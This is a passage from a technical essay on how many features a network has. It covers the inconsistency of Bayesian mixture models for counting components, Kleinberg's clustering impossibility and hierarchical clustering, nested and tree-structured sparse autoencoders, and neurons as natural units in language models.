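The same reasoning applies to an extra cluster of any small number $k$ of points. For large $n$, the ways of splitting off $k$ points have a combined posterior probability of about $1/k$ times that of a single cluster. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without bound, so two clusters become far more probable than one as $n$ grows.

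Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (2013) extends the problem to Pitman–Yor mixtures and many other component shapes, though for these it proves only the weaker result that the posterior probability of the true number of components doesn't approach 1. On simulated data from four Gaussians, a typical sample from the posterior had four large clusters and two tiny ones.

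The tiny clusters barely change the estimated distribution of the data, and Miller and Harrison call Dirichlet process mixtures "superb" for estimating it. But they object to using the mixtures to count components, as biologists had been doing, for example, to work out how many populations a sample of 216 impalas came from.

### When the components have the wrong shape

A more direct approach is to put a prior on the number of components. The model draws a finite number of components, then the size and position of each. Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior of such a model settles on the true number if the model assumes the right shape for the components.

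Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, show that if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, then under mild assumptions the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to 0 as the data grows. For example, if the true clusters follow Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians, no finite number of Gaussians reproduces them exactly. As with BIC, enough data therefore always justifies adding more.

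Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to simulated samples of 50 to 10,000 points. The posterior concentrated on two components when the data came from two Gaussians, but the number of components kept rising as the sample grew when the data came from two Laplace distributions. It also kept rising when 99% of the data came from two Gaussians and 1% from a Laplace distribution.

The same pattern appeared in real gene expression data from mouse brain cells. The posterior matched the known number of groups with 100 cells but shifted to higher numbers as the sample grew towards 3,008. It was quite concentrated at each large sample size, so a researcher with only one sample would have had no warning that the answer depended on the sample's size.

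Setting an upper limit on the number of components doesn't help, because the posterior usually concentrates at that limit, so the result is the number the user chose.

### Remedies, and how much the problem matters

Miller and Harrison's result assumes a fixed $\alpha$. In their argument, the odds of one extra cluster are proportional to $\alpha$, so a smaller value makes extra clusters less likely. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, therefore put a prior on $\alpha$, as most users already do. They prove that the posterior can then settle on the true number of clusters, with $\alpha$ shrinking towards 0 as the data grows.

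Ascolani and colleagues prove their main theorem only for one-dimensional clusters that have a known, bounded shape, such as a uniform distribution, and are too far apart to overlap, which excludes ordinary Gaussian clusters. They also expect that even a small error in the assumed shape would make the number of clusters diverge again.

Another remedy is to correct the fitted mixture afterwards. Guha and colleagues' merge-truncate-merge algorithm combines components that are nearly the same and removes those with very little weight. In *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) prove that the algorithm recovers the true number of components for a wider range of models than originally shown, including some Pitman–Yor mixtures. Chaumeny and colleagues point out that the cutoff for removing small clusters depends on how fast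 the particular model converges, which makes the algorithm harder to use in practice.

Chaumeny and colleagues measured how large the errors are in practice, which theorems about unlimited data don't show. They generated 50 datasets of 10,000 points from four overlapping Gaussians, the smallest of which contained 1% of the points. The Dirichlet process mixture tended to produce too many clusters. But analysts usually report one representative clustering instead of the whole posterior. Two common methods of choosing it gave four clusters in all 50 datasets, while another gave 161 on one dataset.

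The representative clusterings didn't correct for components of the wrong shape. When Chaumeny and colleagues used components that couldn't tilt on data where one of the true Gaussians was tilted, the best method gave seven clusters in most datasets. In the example they examined, four of the components together covered the tilted Gaussian. This was easy to see in a plot, and they think such results are often still interpretable. It would be much harder to check with thousands of latents in 768 dimensions.

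### What carries over to latents

These theorems are about clusters, so applying them to dictionaries is an inference. The closest direct evidence comes from Elvira and colleagues, who used the Indian buffet process to choose the number of components in principal component analysis. They proved that with $\alpha$ fixed, the posterior doesn't settle on the true number. Even for pure noise, the probability of zero components goes to 0. When they estimated $\alpha$ from the data instead, the number seemed correct in experiments, but they have no proof that it is. Their components are orthogonal, so there can't be more of them than dimensions, whereas SAE dictionaries usually have many more latents than dimensions.

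The problem of wrong shapes probably affects dictionaries too, because they also assume a shape. Each latent represents a single direction at varying strength, and the simplest probability model adds Gaussian noise. A feature that varies continuously along a curve doesn't fit this shape, and neither does one whose direction shifts slightly with context.

BIC would split such a feature once the sample was large enough, as it did with the lopsided cluster. Suppose that a second latent, which adds 768 parameters in GPT-2 Small, raises the log-probability by a net 0.01 on each token where the feature is present. BIC then selects one latent if the feature occurs on 30,000 tokens but two if it occurs on 3 million, so a larger sample produces a larger dictionary for the same network.

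An SAE with a preset width resembles a mixture model with an upper limit on the number of components. If the SAE assumes the wrong shape for features, we should expect it to use all its latents except those that die in training. Finding every latent in use is therefore weak evidence that the network has at least that many features.

Removing small clusters is also riskier for dictionaries. In the widest GPT-2 SAE, the average latent is active on about 0.04% of tokens. Rare latents can represent real but uncommon things, such as the chemical elements Templeton and colleagues found, so a frequency cutoff would remove real features along with spurious ones.

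#### The buffet also favours some splits

The Indian buffet process isn't neutral about feature splitting. In the formula that Elvira and colleagues give for the probability of a whole table, each feature that occurs on $m$ of $N$ items contributes the factor

$$\alpha\,\frac{(N-m)!\,(m-1)!}{N!}$$

In bits, this is about $N\,H(m/N)$ plus a small term that grows only as the logarithm of $m$. $H$ is the same entropy that Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure sums over latents. The prior therefore adds a separate penalty for each feature and favours nearly the same splits as the entropy test.

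In the earlier example of A and B, which occurred together on 8% of inputs, splitting saved about 0.25 bits per input, or 253,000 bits over a million inputs. Storing another 768-dimensional direction at 8 bits per number takes only 6,144 bits, so a buffet prior would strongly favour the split dictionary.

A different prior could allow features to depend on each other, but choosing it would mean deciding which combinations count as one feature. Leaving the number open therefore replaces the choice of dictionary size with choices of $\alpha$, the discount and the assumed shape of a feature. These choices are at least explicit, and researchers can check their effect by fitting the same model to increasingly large samples of activations. If the number of latents keeps rising with the sample size, it isn't a count of the network's features.

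## Keeping a hierarchy instead of choosing one level

A decomposition could keep both "dog" and "labrador" and record that the second falls within the first, as biologists do with species and genera. Clustering theory gives another reason to try this, because any method that returns only one level must violate at least one of three conditions that seem reasonable.

### Three conditions that no single grouping meets

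Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distances between points and return one grouping. The conditions are:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups. A method that groups towns should give the same answer in miles as in kilometres.
- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the answer for some set of distances. A method that always returns two groups fails, because no map could make it return three.
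- **Consistency:** the groups stay the same if towns in the same group move closer together and towns in different groups move further apart.

A short argument shows that the three conditions conflict. Suppose a method meets all of them and has to group three towns. By richness, some distances between the towns, say 2, 3 and 4 km, make the method put them all in one group. Other distances, say 5, 6 and 7 km, make it leave each town on its own.

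Dividing the second set of distances by three gives about 1.7, 2 and 2.3 km. Scale invariance requires the method to still leave every town on its own. But each of these distances is shorter than the matching one in the first set, where all three towns shared a group, so consistency requires the method to return one group. Dividing by a large enough number produces the same contradiction whatever the original distances are.

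Kleinberg's own proof shows that granularity is built into any method that is scale invariant and consistent. Such a method can't return a grouping for one set of distances and a finer version of that grouping for another. If it can sort some animals into "dogs" and "cats", it can never sort the same animals into "labradors", "poodles" and "cats", whatever the distances are.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, an old method that starts with every point on its own and repeatedly joins the two groups with the smallest gap between them. It eventually puts everything in one group, so someone has to decide when to stop. Here are three stopping rules applied to towns at 0, 1, 10 and 12 km along a road:

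| Stop when | Groups | Condition broken | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| two groups remain | {0, 1}, {10, 12} | Richness | It can never return one group or three |
| the next gap is over 3 | {0, 1}, {10, 12} | Scale invariance | With distances in metres, no towns join |
| the next gap is over a tenth of the longest distance | {0, 1}, {10}, {12} | Consistency | Moving the last two towns to 100 and 102 joins them |

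In the last row, the move only lengthens distances between groups. But it raises the longest distance from 12 to 102, so a gap of 2 now falls below the limit.

### Is consistency too strict?

Most of the criticism has focused on consistency. Suppose a method groups the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 together, and the points then move to 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. Every distance has shrunk, so consistency requires the method to keep the single group, even though the points now form two obvious pairs. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, see this as the central problem. Tightening a group can create new groups inside it, and a single grouping can't show both levels.

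Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2022), in *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy*, give a larger example, with points drawn from eight bell-shaped clouds. They ran k-means with different numbers of clusters and measured how much of the variance each clustering explained. A rule based on the sharpest drop in improvement gave eight clusters. After a change that consistency permits, the same rule gave two, with a smaller peak at four. They also object to richness because a sample of $n$ points can show at most $n$ groups, and richness always allows a larger sample to contain more, so no sample could determine the structure.

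Kleinberg was aware of the problem with consistency. According to *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (Arias-Castro and Coda, 2024), he also considered a weaker version, in which the change may split or merge groups. Some methods meet this version along with the other two conditions. The weaker version is reasonable, but it drops the idea that stronger evidence for a grouping should not change its level of detail.

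Another way to avoid the contradiction is to tell the method how many groups to return. Zadeh and Ben-David (2009), in *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, replace richness with the requirement that the method can produce every grouping into $k$ groups, where $k$ is part of the input. Single linkage and at least one other method then meet all the conditions. The user supplies the granularity, which is like treating a dictionary's width as given.

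### Does a tree escape?

Single linkage without a stopping rule gives a tree in which each merge joins two groups into a larger one. Jardine and Sibson argued for this method around 1970. According to Arias-Castro and Coda, Jardine and Sibson listed properties that a hierarchical method should have and knew of no other method with all of them. Zadeh and Ben-David find this less convincing, because one of the properties amounts to a criterion that only single linkage optimises.

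Carlsson and Mémoli proved a cleaner result in *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg* (2008) and developed it further in *Classifying Clustering Schemes* (2010). Their trees record the distance $t$ at which points come to share a group. Apart from technicalities, they require that:

- two points on their own join when $t$ reaches the distance between them;
- no points join while $t$ is below the smallest distance in the data;
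- adding points, moving points closer together or merging them never separates points that already shared a group at $t$.

Only single linkage meets these conditions. If a chain of points leads from A to B in steps no longer than $t$, the two ends of each step would join if they were the only data. Adding the rest of the data can't separate them, so A and B share a group. If there is no such chain, we can merge each set of points linked by chains into one point. The remaining distances are all longer than $t$, so nothing joins, and A and B can't have shared a group before the merging.

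The result also shows a weakness of single linkage. Eleven points in a row, spaced 1 apart, all join at $t = 1$, although the two ends are 10 apart. A few intermediate points can therefore connect two groups that most people would keep separate.

Arias-Castro and Coda find it unclear whether Carlsson and Mémoli's theorem proves that Kleinberg's result doesn't apply to trees, as some have claimed, because the theorem's conditions don't closely match Kleinberg's. They define the correct tree for a whole population instead of a sample. They start with a density (how thickly the data fills each region) that is constant within each of a finite number of regions. They then require each cluster to be connected, to have lower density all around it, and never to split a connected region of constant density.

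Each such density has exactly one finest tree that meets these requirements. Under mild conditions, extending the definition to smooth densities gives a tree that the statistician Hartigan had proposed decades earlier. Its clusters at a given level are the connected pieces of the region where the density is at or above that level. Raising the level breaks clusters into smaller ones. A density with peaks of height 5 and 3 and a valley of height 2 between them has one cluster up to level 2, two clusters between 2 and 3, and one small cluster above 3.

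This definition avoids one of the problems with k-means because it doesn't divide evenly spread data. If a model's weekday activations filled a ring evenly, the ring would be one cluster. If they bunched around seven points, the tree would have the ring at one level and the seven days at another. But the density of activations depends on which texts researchers feed the model as well as on the model. Density is also very hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions.

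#### Many valid trees

In September 2026, Kuroda and colleagues settled whether trees can meet conditions like Kleinberg's. Their versions of richness and consistency apply to any grouping in the tree, meaning any set of its clusters that covers every point exactly once. Consistency requires that strengthening a grouping in the tree leaves it there, though the rest of the tree may change. They also require that relabelling the points doesn't affect the result, and call a method admissible if it meets all four conditions.

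The contradiction for the three towns disappears, because every tree contains both the single large group and the separate points. Among the standard linkage methods, only single linkage satisfies all the conditions, in a version that joins tied groups simultaneously. Complete, average and Ward linkage each break at least one.

But Kuroda and colleagues prove that there are uncountably many admissible methods besides single linkage. Some differ only in how much detail they keep. Setting aside the whole set and the single points, single linkage returns {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 5} on a five-point example in the paper. A method that accepts a group only if every member is closer to all the other members than to any outsider returns just {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. A stricter method returns no intermediate groups.

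Other admissible methods contradict each other. Suppose A and B are 1 apart, C is 3 from A and 4 from B, D is 3.2 from both, and C and D are 4.7 apart. Single linkage uses the shortest distance to the pair {A, B}, so it adds C first and forms {A, B, C}. Bryant and Berry's method, which is also admissible, uses average distances, so it accepts {A, B, D}. No tree can contain both clusters, because they overlap and neither contains the other. Kuroda and colleagues call such methods incompatible and show that uncountably many admissible methods are incompatible with each other.

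Every admissible method keeps any group that is compact enough relative to its distance from everything else, but the required compactness varies by method. No intermediate group appears in every admissible tree, because for any such group, some admissible method is strict enough to exclude it.

Kuroda and colleagues get more agreement by also requiring that, if the distances already correspond exactly to a tree, the method return that tree. Every method that also meets this condition keeps any group in which the largest distance between two members is smaller than the smallest distance from a member to a non-member.

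So a user who keeps the whole tree can avoid picking a level but must still choose which tree to use. If a network's concepts formed tight groups within tight groups, that choice would hardly matter, because the reasonable methods would produce the same tree. Where the groups are less well separated, the conditions don't determine which tree is right.

### Nested dictionaries: the Matryoshka SAE

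A tree of inputs can't describe everything a dictionary does. The set of countries and the set of words starting with C share members such as "Canada", but neither set contains the other, so one tree can't include both. A dictionary with several levels can avoid this problem by arranging latents instead of inputs, since several latents can be active on the same input.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a hierarchy by training dictionaries of several sizes, each contained in the next. Their main SAE for Gemma-2-2B has five nested dictionaries, made up of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, the last being the full SAE.

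For each activation vector, training works as follows:

1. The encoder calculates all the activations once and keeps the largest. It uses BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch.
2. The decoder reconstructs the vector using only the active latents among the first 2,048.
3. It adds the contributions of the next group of latents to get a second reconstruction, and continues until it has five.
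4. The loss adds up the errors of all five.

In symbols, with $M$ the set of dictionary sizes,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \le m} f_j(x)\, w_j\Big) \Big\rVert^2$$

plus a term that revives dead latents. Here $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. A latent among the first 2,048 affects all five errors, while one in the last group affects only the fifth.

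The labrador example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose that "dog" and "labrador" have directions at right angles and a strength of 1, and that there are two dictionary sizes. The "dog" latent is in the inner dictionary and the "labrador" latent is only in the full one. The squared errors on a labrador, whose vector is $(1, 1)$, are:

| | Inner dictionary | Full dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
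| Both latents active | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Labrador" latent absorbs "dog" | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The loss of an ordinary SAE includes only the error of the full dictionary, so absorption doesn't increase the loss, and it frees an active latent for something else. The loss of a Matryoshka SAE also includes the error of the inner dictionary. If the "dog" latent is inactive on a labrador, the inner dictionary has nothing to reconstruct the labrador with, and its error rises. Absorption can still happen, but only if the freed latent reduces error elsewhere by more than this increase.

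#### Results on absorption

Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, the latents for parent features stayed inactive whenever their child features were present. The Matryoshka SAE kept the parent latents active and recovered the true feature directions with little overlap.

They then looked at a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and another for female words in general, including "Lily".

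On Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of the same width, each with an average of 40 active latents:

| | Matryoshka | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter test | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka latents were also harder to break down. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in their directions, compared with 55% for the latents of an ordinary SAE. The Matryoshka SAE was better at removing one concept without disturbing others. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, its scores mostly improved or held steady, while those of other designs often got worse.

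These results show that a larger dictionary can keep its broad latents. But 40 active latents may be too few for this model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated around 200, and too low a limit makes absorption worse. Bussmann and colleagues report less absorption than in other designs over a wide range of L0 values, so the low setting probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. In Peng and colleagues' embedding models, though, ordinary SAEs with enough active latents recovered lost parents without nested losses.

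The absorption figures also come from the same spelling task as most of the earlier evidence. On models that play chess and Othello, where researchers know which board features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs, and slightly worse when many latents were active.

#### What the nesting costs

Training with five sizes took about 50% longer, and reconstruction was slightly worse. At higher L0 values, the Matryoshka reconstruction worsened Gemma's predictions about as much as an ordinary one did, so the extra error may matter little in practice.

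The user also has to choose how many dictionary sizes to use and how much weight each gets in the loss. With three sizes instead of five, the SAE preserved the model's predictions better, but absorption was worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the predictions were preserved less well and the scores for written explanations fell. Giving the larger dictionaries more weight made the SAE behave more like an ordinary one. Bussmann and colleagues regard five sizes as a reasonable compromise, and they don't suggest that Gemma has five levels of concepts.

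Group sizes matter because the loss only discourages absorption of a parent by latents in later groups. If "dog" and "labrador" are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and the loss penalizes absorption no more than an ordinary SAE's does. A parent gets an early place by removing a lot of error, which depends more on how common it is than on how broad it is. A latent for the word "the" could easily get an early place because it is common, even though it is narrow, while a broad latent for minerals might end up in the same group as its children.

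Consistent with this, in a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, about 22 of the 32 latents active on average were among the first 2,304, and the other 10 were among the remaining 34,560.

Bussmann and colleagues tried drawing new sizes at random for each batch, which avoids fixed boundaries between groups, but the results were similar or slightly worse.

Nesting can also introduce a new distortion into the broad latents. Dorrell showed that a dictionary too small for a "labrador" latent should mix some "labrador" into its "dog" latent, and the inner dictionary is one of these. If a tenth of dogs are labradors and there are two dictionary sizes, the best "dog" direction in the example above leans about 3 degrees towards "labrador". That is far less than the 45 degrees by which the "labrador" latent leans towards "dog" under full absorption, but the features still aren't perfectly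 clean. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the latents aren't guaranteed to be the same across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Building the levels into the architecture

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which latents are the parents of which others. Bussmann and colleagues looked for these links afterwards by checking which latents were active together. For example, they found a latent for sports teams with child latents for team rankings and headlines about teams.

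When latents were traced through ordinary SAEs of increasing size, some had several parents. Drawing them as a tree meant keeping only the strongest link for each latent, so the tidy picture partly reflects that choice.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) build the hierarchy into the SAE from the start. The top level works like an ordinary TopK SAE, and each top-level latent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sub-latents. A sub-latent can be active only if its parent is, and only one sub-latent per parent can be active at a time. The design is based on evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the "dog" direction plus a further direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

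Muchane and colleagues' hierarchical SAE for Gemma 2-2B has a top-level latent that responds to marriage, with sub-latents for divorce and engagement. The hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level latents. It also showed less absorption, and its absorption rate rose more slowly with width. When they compared the eight strongest latents on English sentences with the eight strongest on their French translations, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 differed, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

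Part of the gain in reconstruction must come from the additional capacity. With 32 parents active, the hierarchical SAE can also use 32 sub-latents, while the ordinary SAE has only its 32 latents. This adds little computation, because the hierarchical SAE runs only the small SAEs of active parents.

However, the hierarchy always has two levels, and every parent latent has the same number of slots for sub-latents, so weekdays get as many as dog breeds. Each sub-latent also has only one parent, so if "Stanford" is a sub-latent of "Bay Area", a latent for universities would need its own copy of "Stanford".

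#### One latent at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces MP-SAE, which leaves the number of levels open. It replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the latent whose direction best matches the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left. The user can choose any number of steps, even after training, and the error never rises from one step to the next.

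After each step of MP-SAE, the residual is orthogonal to the latent just chosen. This suits hierarchies in which parent and child directions are orthogonal but siblings may overlap. On artificial trees of this kind, MP-SAE preserved the relations between and within levels better than the other designs.

The same property can cause mistakes when parents and children overlap. In the earlier "Canada" example, the vector was $(2.6, 0.8)$ and the sensible reading was 2 parts "country" and 1 part "North America". With that dictionary, matching pursuit first takes 2.6 parts "country", which leaves $(0, 0.8)$. It then picks "verb" as the best match for the remainder and returns the silly reading. Training might change the directions to prevent this, but greedily choosing the broadest match can make the next choice wrong.

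#### Which pairs are really parent and child?

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared MP-SAE with other designs on GPT-2 Small. MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but did worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting, and its latents were less interpretable.

The Tree SAE combines nested losses with explicit parents. The user sets the number of layers (two or four in the experiments) and the number of latents in each. Every latent belongs to one parent in an earlier layer or directly to the root, and it can be active only if its parent is. During training, the algorithm periodically moves latents that have been inactive for over ten million tokens to parents with a lot of remaining error, so the tree's shape partly adapts to the data.

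Cao and colleagues also show that activity alone can suggest false parent-child relationships. One of their latents responds to time words, such as "today", "morning" and weekdays. A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like its child because the time latent was active whenever the party latent was. But the time latent was only weakly active on those words, and the two are unrelated. Another latent, with no obvious meaning, was active on about 20% of tokens and seemed to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

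They therefore add a second test. A linear probe learns the direction $d^*$ that best detects where the child is active, and the score for the pair is

$$\min\big(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}}\big)$$

where the other two vectors are the decoder directions of the child and parent. A high score means that both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept. The political latent's supposed parent scored poorly.

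Peng and colleagues' earlier evidence for hierarchies may include false pairs like these, because they counted parent-child pairs by how often latents were active together. Nobody has reported how many of those pairs would pass the stricter test.

Tree SAEs contained many more pairs that passed the stricter test than the other designs did, partly because Cao and colleagues designed the loss to encourage what the test measures. Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better. They also had many dead latents, and some of their built-in pairs still failed the test.

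#### Found or imposed

| | Who fixes the levels | Where the links come from |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | The user sets the number and sizes of the dictionaries | Researchers look for them after training |
| Hierarchical SAE | The architecture has two levels, and the user sets the number of children | The architecture imposes them, and training gives them meaning |
| MP-SAE | Nobody, but the user sets the number of steps | The model has no explicit links |
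| Tree SAE | The user sets the number and sizes of the layers | The architecture imposes a tree, and training moves silent latents |

A tree imposed by an SAE's architecture is weak evidence that the network has one, because the SAE would produce a tree even for features with no hierarchy. For example, if the three colours and three shapes all have a strength of 1, a hierarchical SAE with only three top-level latents could put the colours at the top and learn "square" three times, once under each colour. It could equally put the shapes at the top and learn "blue" three times.

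Both trees reconstruct every object exactly, and their top levels leave the same error, so reconstruction loss gives no basis for choosing between them. If the network represented colours slightly more strongly than shapes, minimizing the loss would put colours at the top level, even if the network used the two independently. The two trees can't be combined into one, because "blue things" and "squares" overlap without either containing the other, like the groups {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}.

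## Units supplied by the network: neurons and downstream effects

Every method so far requires someone to choose the units, through a width, a prior or the shape of a tree. But a trained network already has units, its neurons, and its architecture fixes how many there are. Its later layers can also be used to test any other unit, because they respond to some differences between activation vectors and not to others.

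### What makes a neuron a unit

A language model's neurons are in its MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. In models such as Llama and Qwen, each neuron reads the incoming vector $x$ along two directions, $g$ and $u$, and computes

$$a(x) = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is close to zero for very negative numbers and close to its input for large positive ones, so $g$ acts as a gate. The neuron then adds $a(x)\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. Since $a(x)$ can be positive or negative, each neuron has two "poles", one that adds $w$ and one that subtracts it.

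Neurons are a non-arbitrary way to divide the layer. The network applies the gate to each neuron separately, so replacing the neurons with other directions in the same space would generally change what the network computes.

### The old case against neurons and the 2026 reply

In 2023, Anthropic gave an example of why neurons seemed to be the wrong unit. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained this by superposition.

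*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread this evidence. Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements but kept its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained version.

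Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one concept and extended outward from it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

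These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations gives it more jobs. The percentages also depend on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two. The same choice of granularity arises with SAEs, though Cammarata thinks little in interpretability depends on it.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also sceptical, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

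#### Looking at what neurons add

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in unrelated text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention "John".

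Shone and Dunlap read these outputs with the J-lens, which translates a vector inside the model into the concepts it represents. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

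The 1% figure depends on how well the J-lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens measures how small changes inside the model affect later results and averages these measurements over many tokens. Some tokens give very noisy measurements that distort the average, and their improved version mostly works by discarding these.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026), also from Anthropic, calls neurons polysemantic because each contributes to several features, depending on the context. The "John" neuron fits both accounts because it has a single output but serves two unrelated facts.

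### How many neurons does a token need?

A description made of neurons is useful only if a person doesn't have to read all of them at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some groups of neurons (the experts) on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero left 320 neurons per layer and raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

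AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. To test whether these descriptions predicted what the neurons did, a second model used them to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text, and it was 95% accurate. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also affect the model most.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold. From the published sizes of the two models, that works out at roughly 780 neurons per layer in the smallest and 4,600 in the largest.

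The full list of neurons at one layer is much harder to read than a list of active SAE latents, which usually has between 10 and 200 entries. For a single task, the list of neurons can be far shorter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. They conclude that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do.

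### Is one job the right level of detail?

Neurons also become more specific as a network grows. Cammarata trained versions of the improved Inception model across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This looks a lot like feature splitting, except that the network grows instead of the dictionary.

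An SAE's latents can split as the SAE grows, even though the network stays the same. But if a car neuron splits when the network grows, the network itself has started to compute with finer distinctions. The neurons' granularity is therefore a fact about that network, not about cars or networks in general. It also depends on the number of neurons, which the developers chose, probably with cost and performance in mind.

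Even within one network, a neuron can be too coarse for one purpose and too fine for another. The "John" neuron is too coarse for telling whether the model is representing the Bible or passwords. A single neuron is too fine for studying grammar, because subject-verb agreement involves about 100 neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are also spread across neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

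Neurons have had mixed results in practical tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One possible reason is that "harmful" covers many different things, and no single neuron detects them all.

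#### The residual stream has no neurons

Many of the SAEs discussed so far describe the residual stream, which has no neurons to use as units. No gate acts on the stream's individual entries, so, apart from details of normalization, we could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing what the model computes. The stream's 768 entries in GPT-2 Small are therefore not natural units in the way neurons are.

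We can trace the residual stream back to the neurons that contributed to it, but they account for only part of it. After eight layers of GPT-2 Small, the stream contains the outputs of 24,576 neurons, plus the original token's vector and everything the attention layers have added. A concept that many neurons produce together also can't be traced to a single one.

### Merging latents that have the same effect

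Another way to let the network decide is to count two latents as one unit if later layers treat them alike. Suppose a later layer reads the activation vector through a matrix $R$. Latents with directions $w_i$ and $w_j$ are interchangeable for that layer, at equal activations, if

$$R\,w_i = R\,w_j$$

Whether two latents count as one unit or two depends on which later computations we include. For example, the combined latents "blue square" and "red square" have directions $(0.71, 0, 0.71)$ and $(0, 0.71, 0.71)$ in terms of blue, red and square. A layer that reads only "square" gets 0.71 from either latent, so the two count as one unit, but a layer that reads "blue" gets 0.71 from the first and 0 from the second, so they count as two.

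#### A variable with two values and ten latents

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied a task where researchers already knew a lot about what the network computes. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three variables describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

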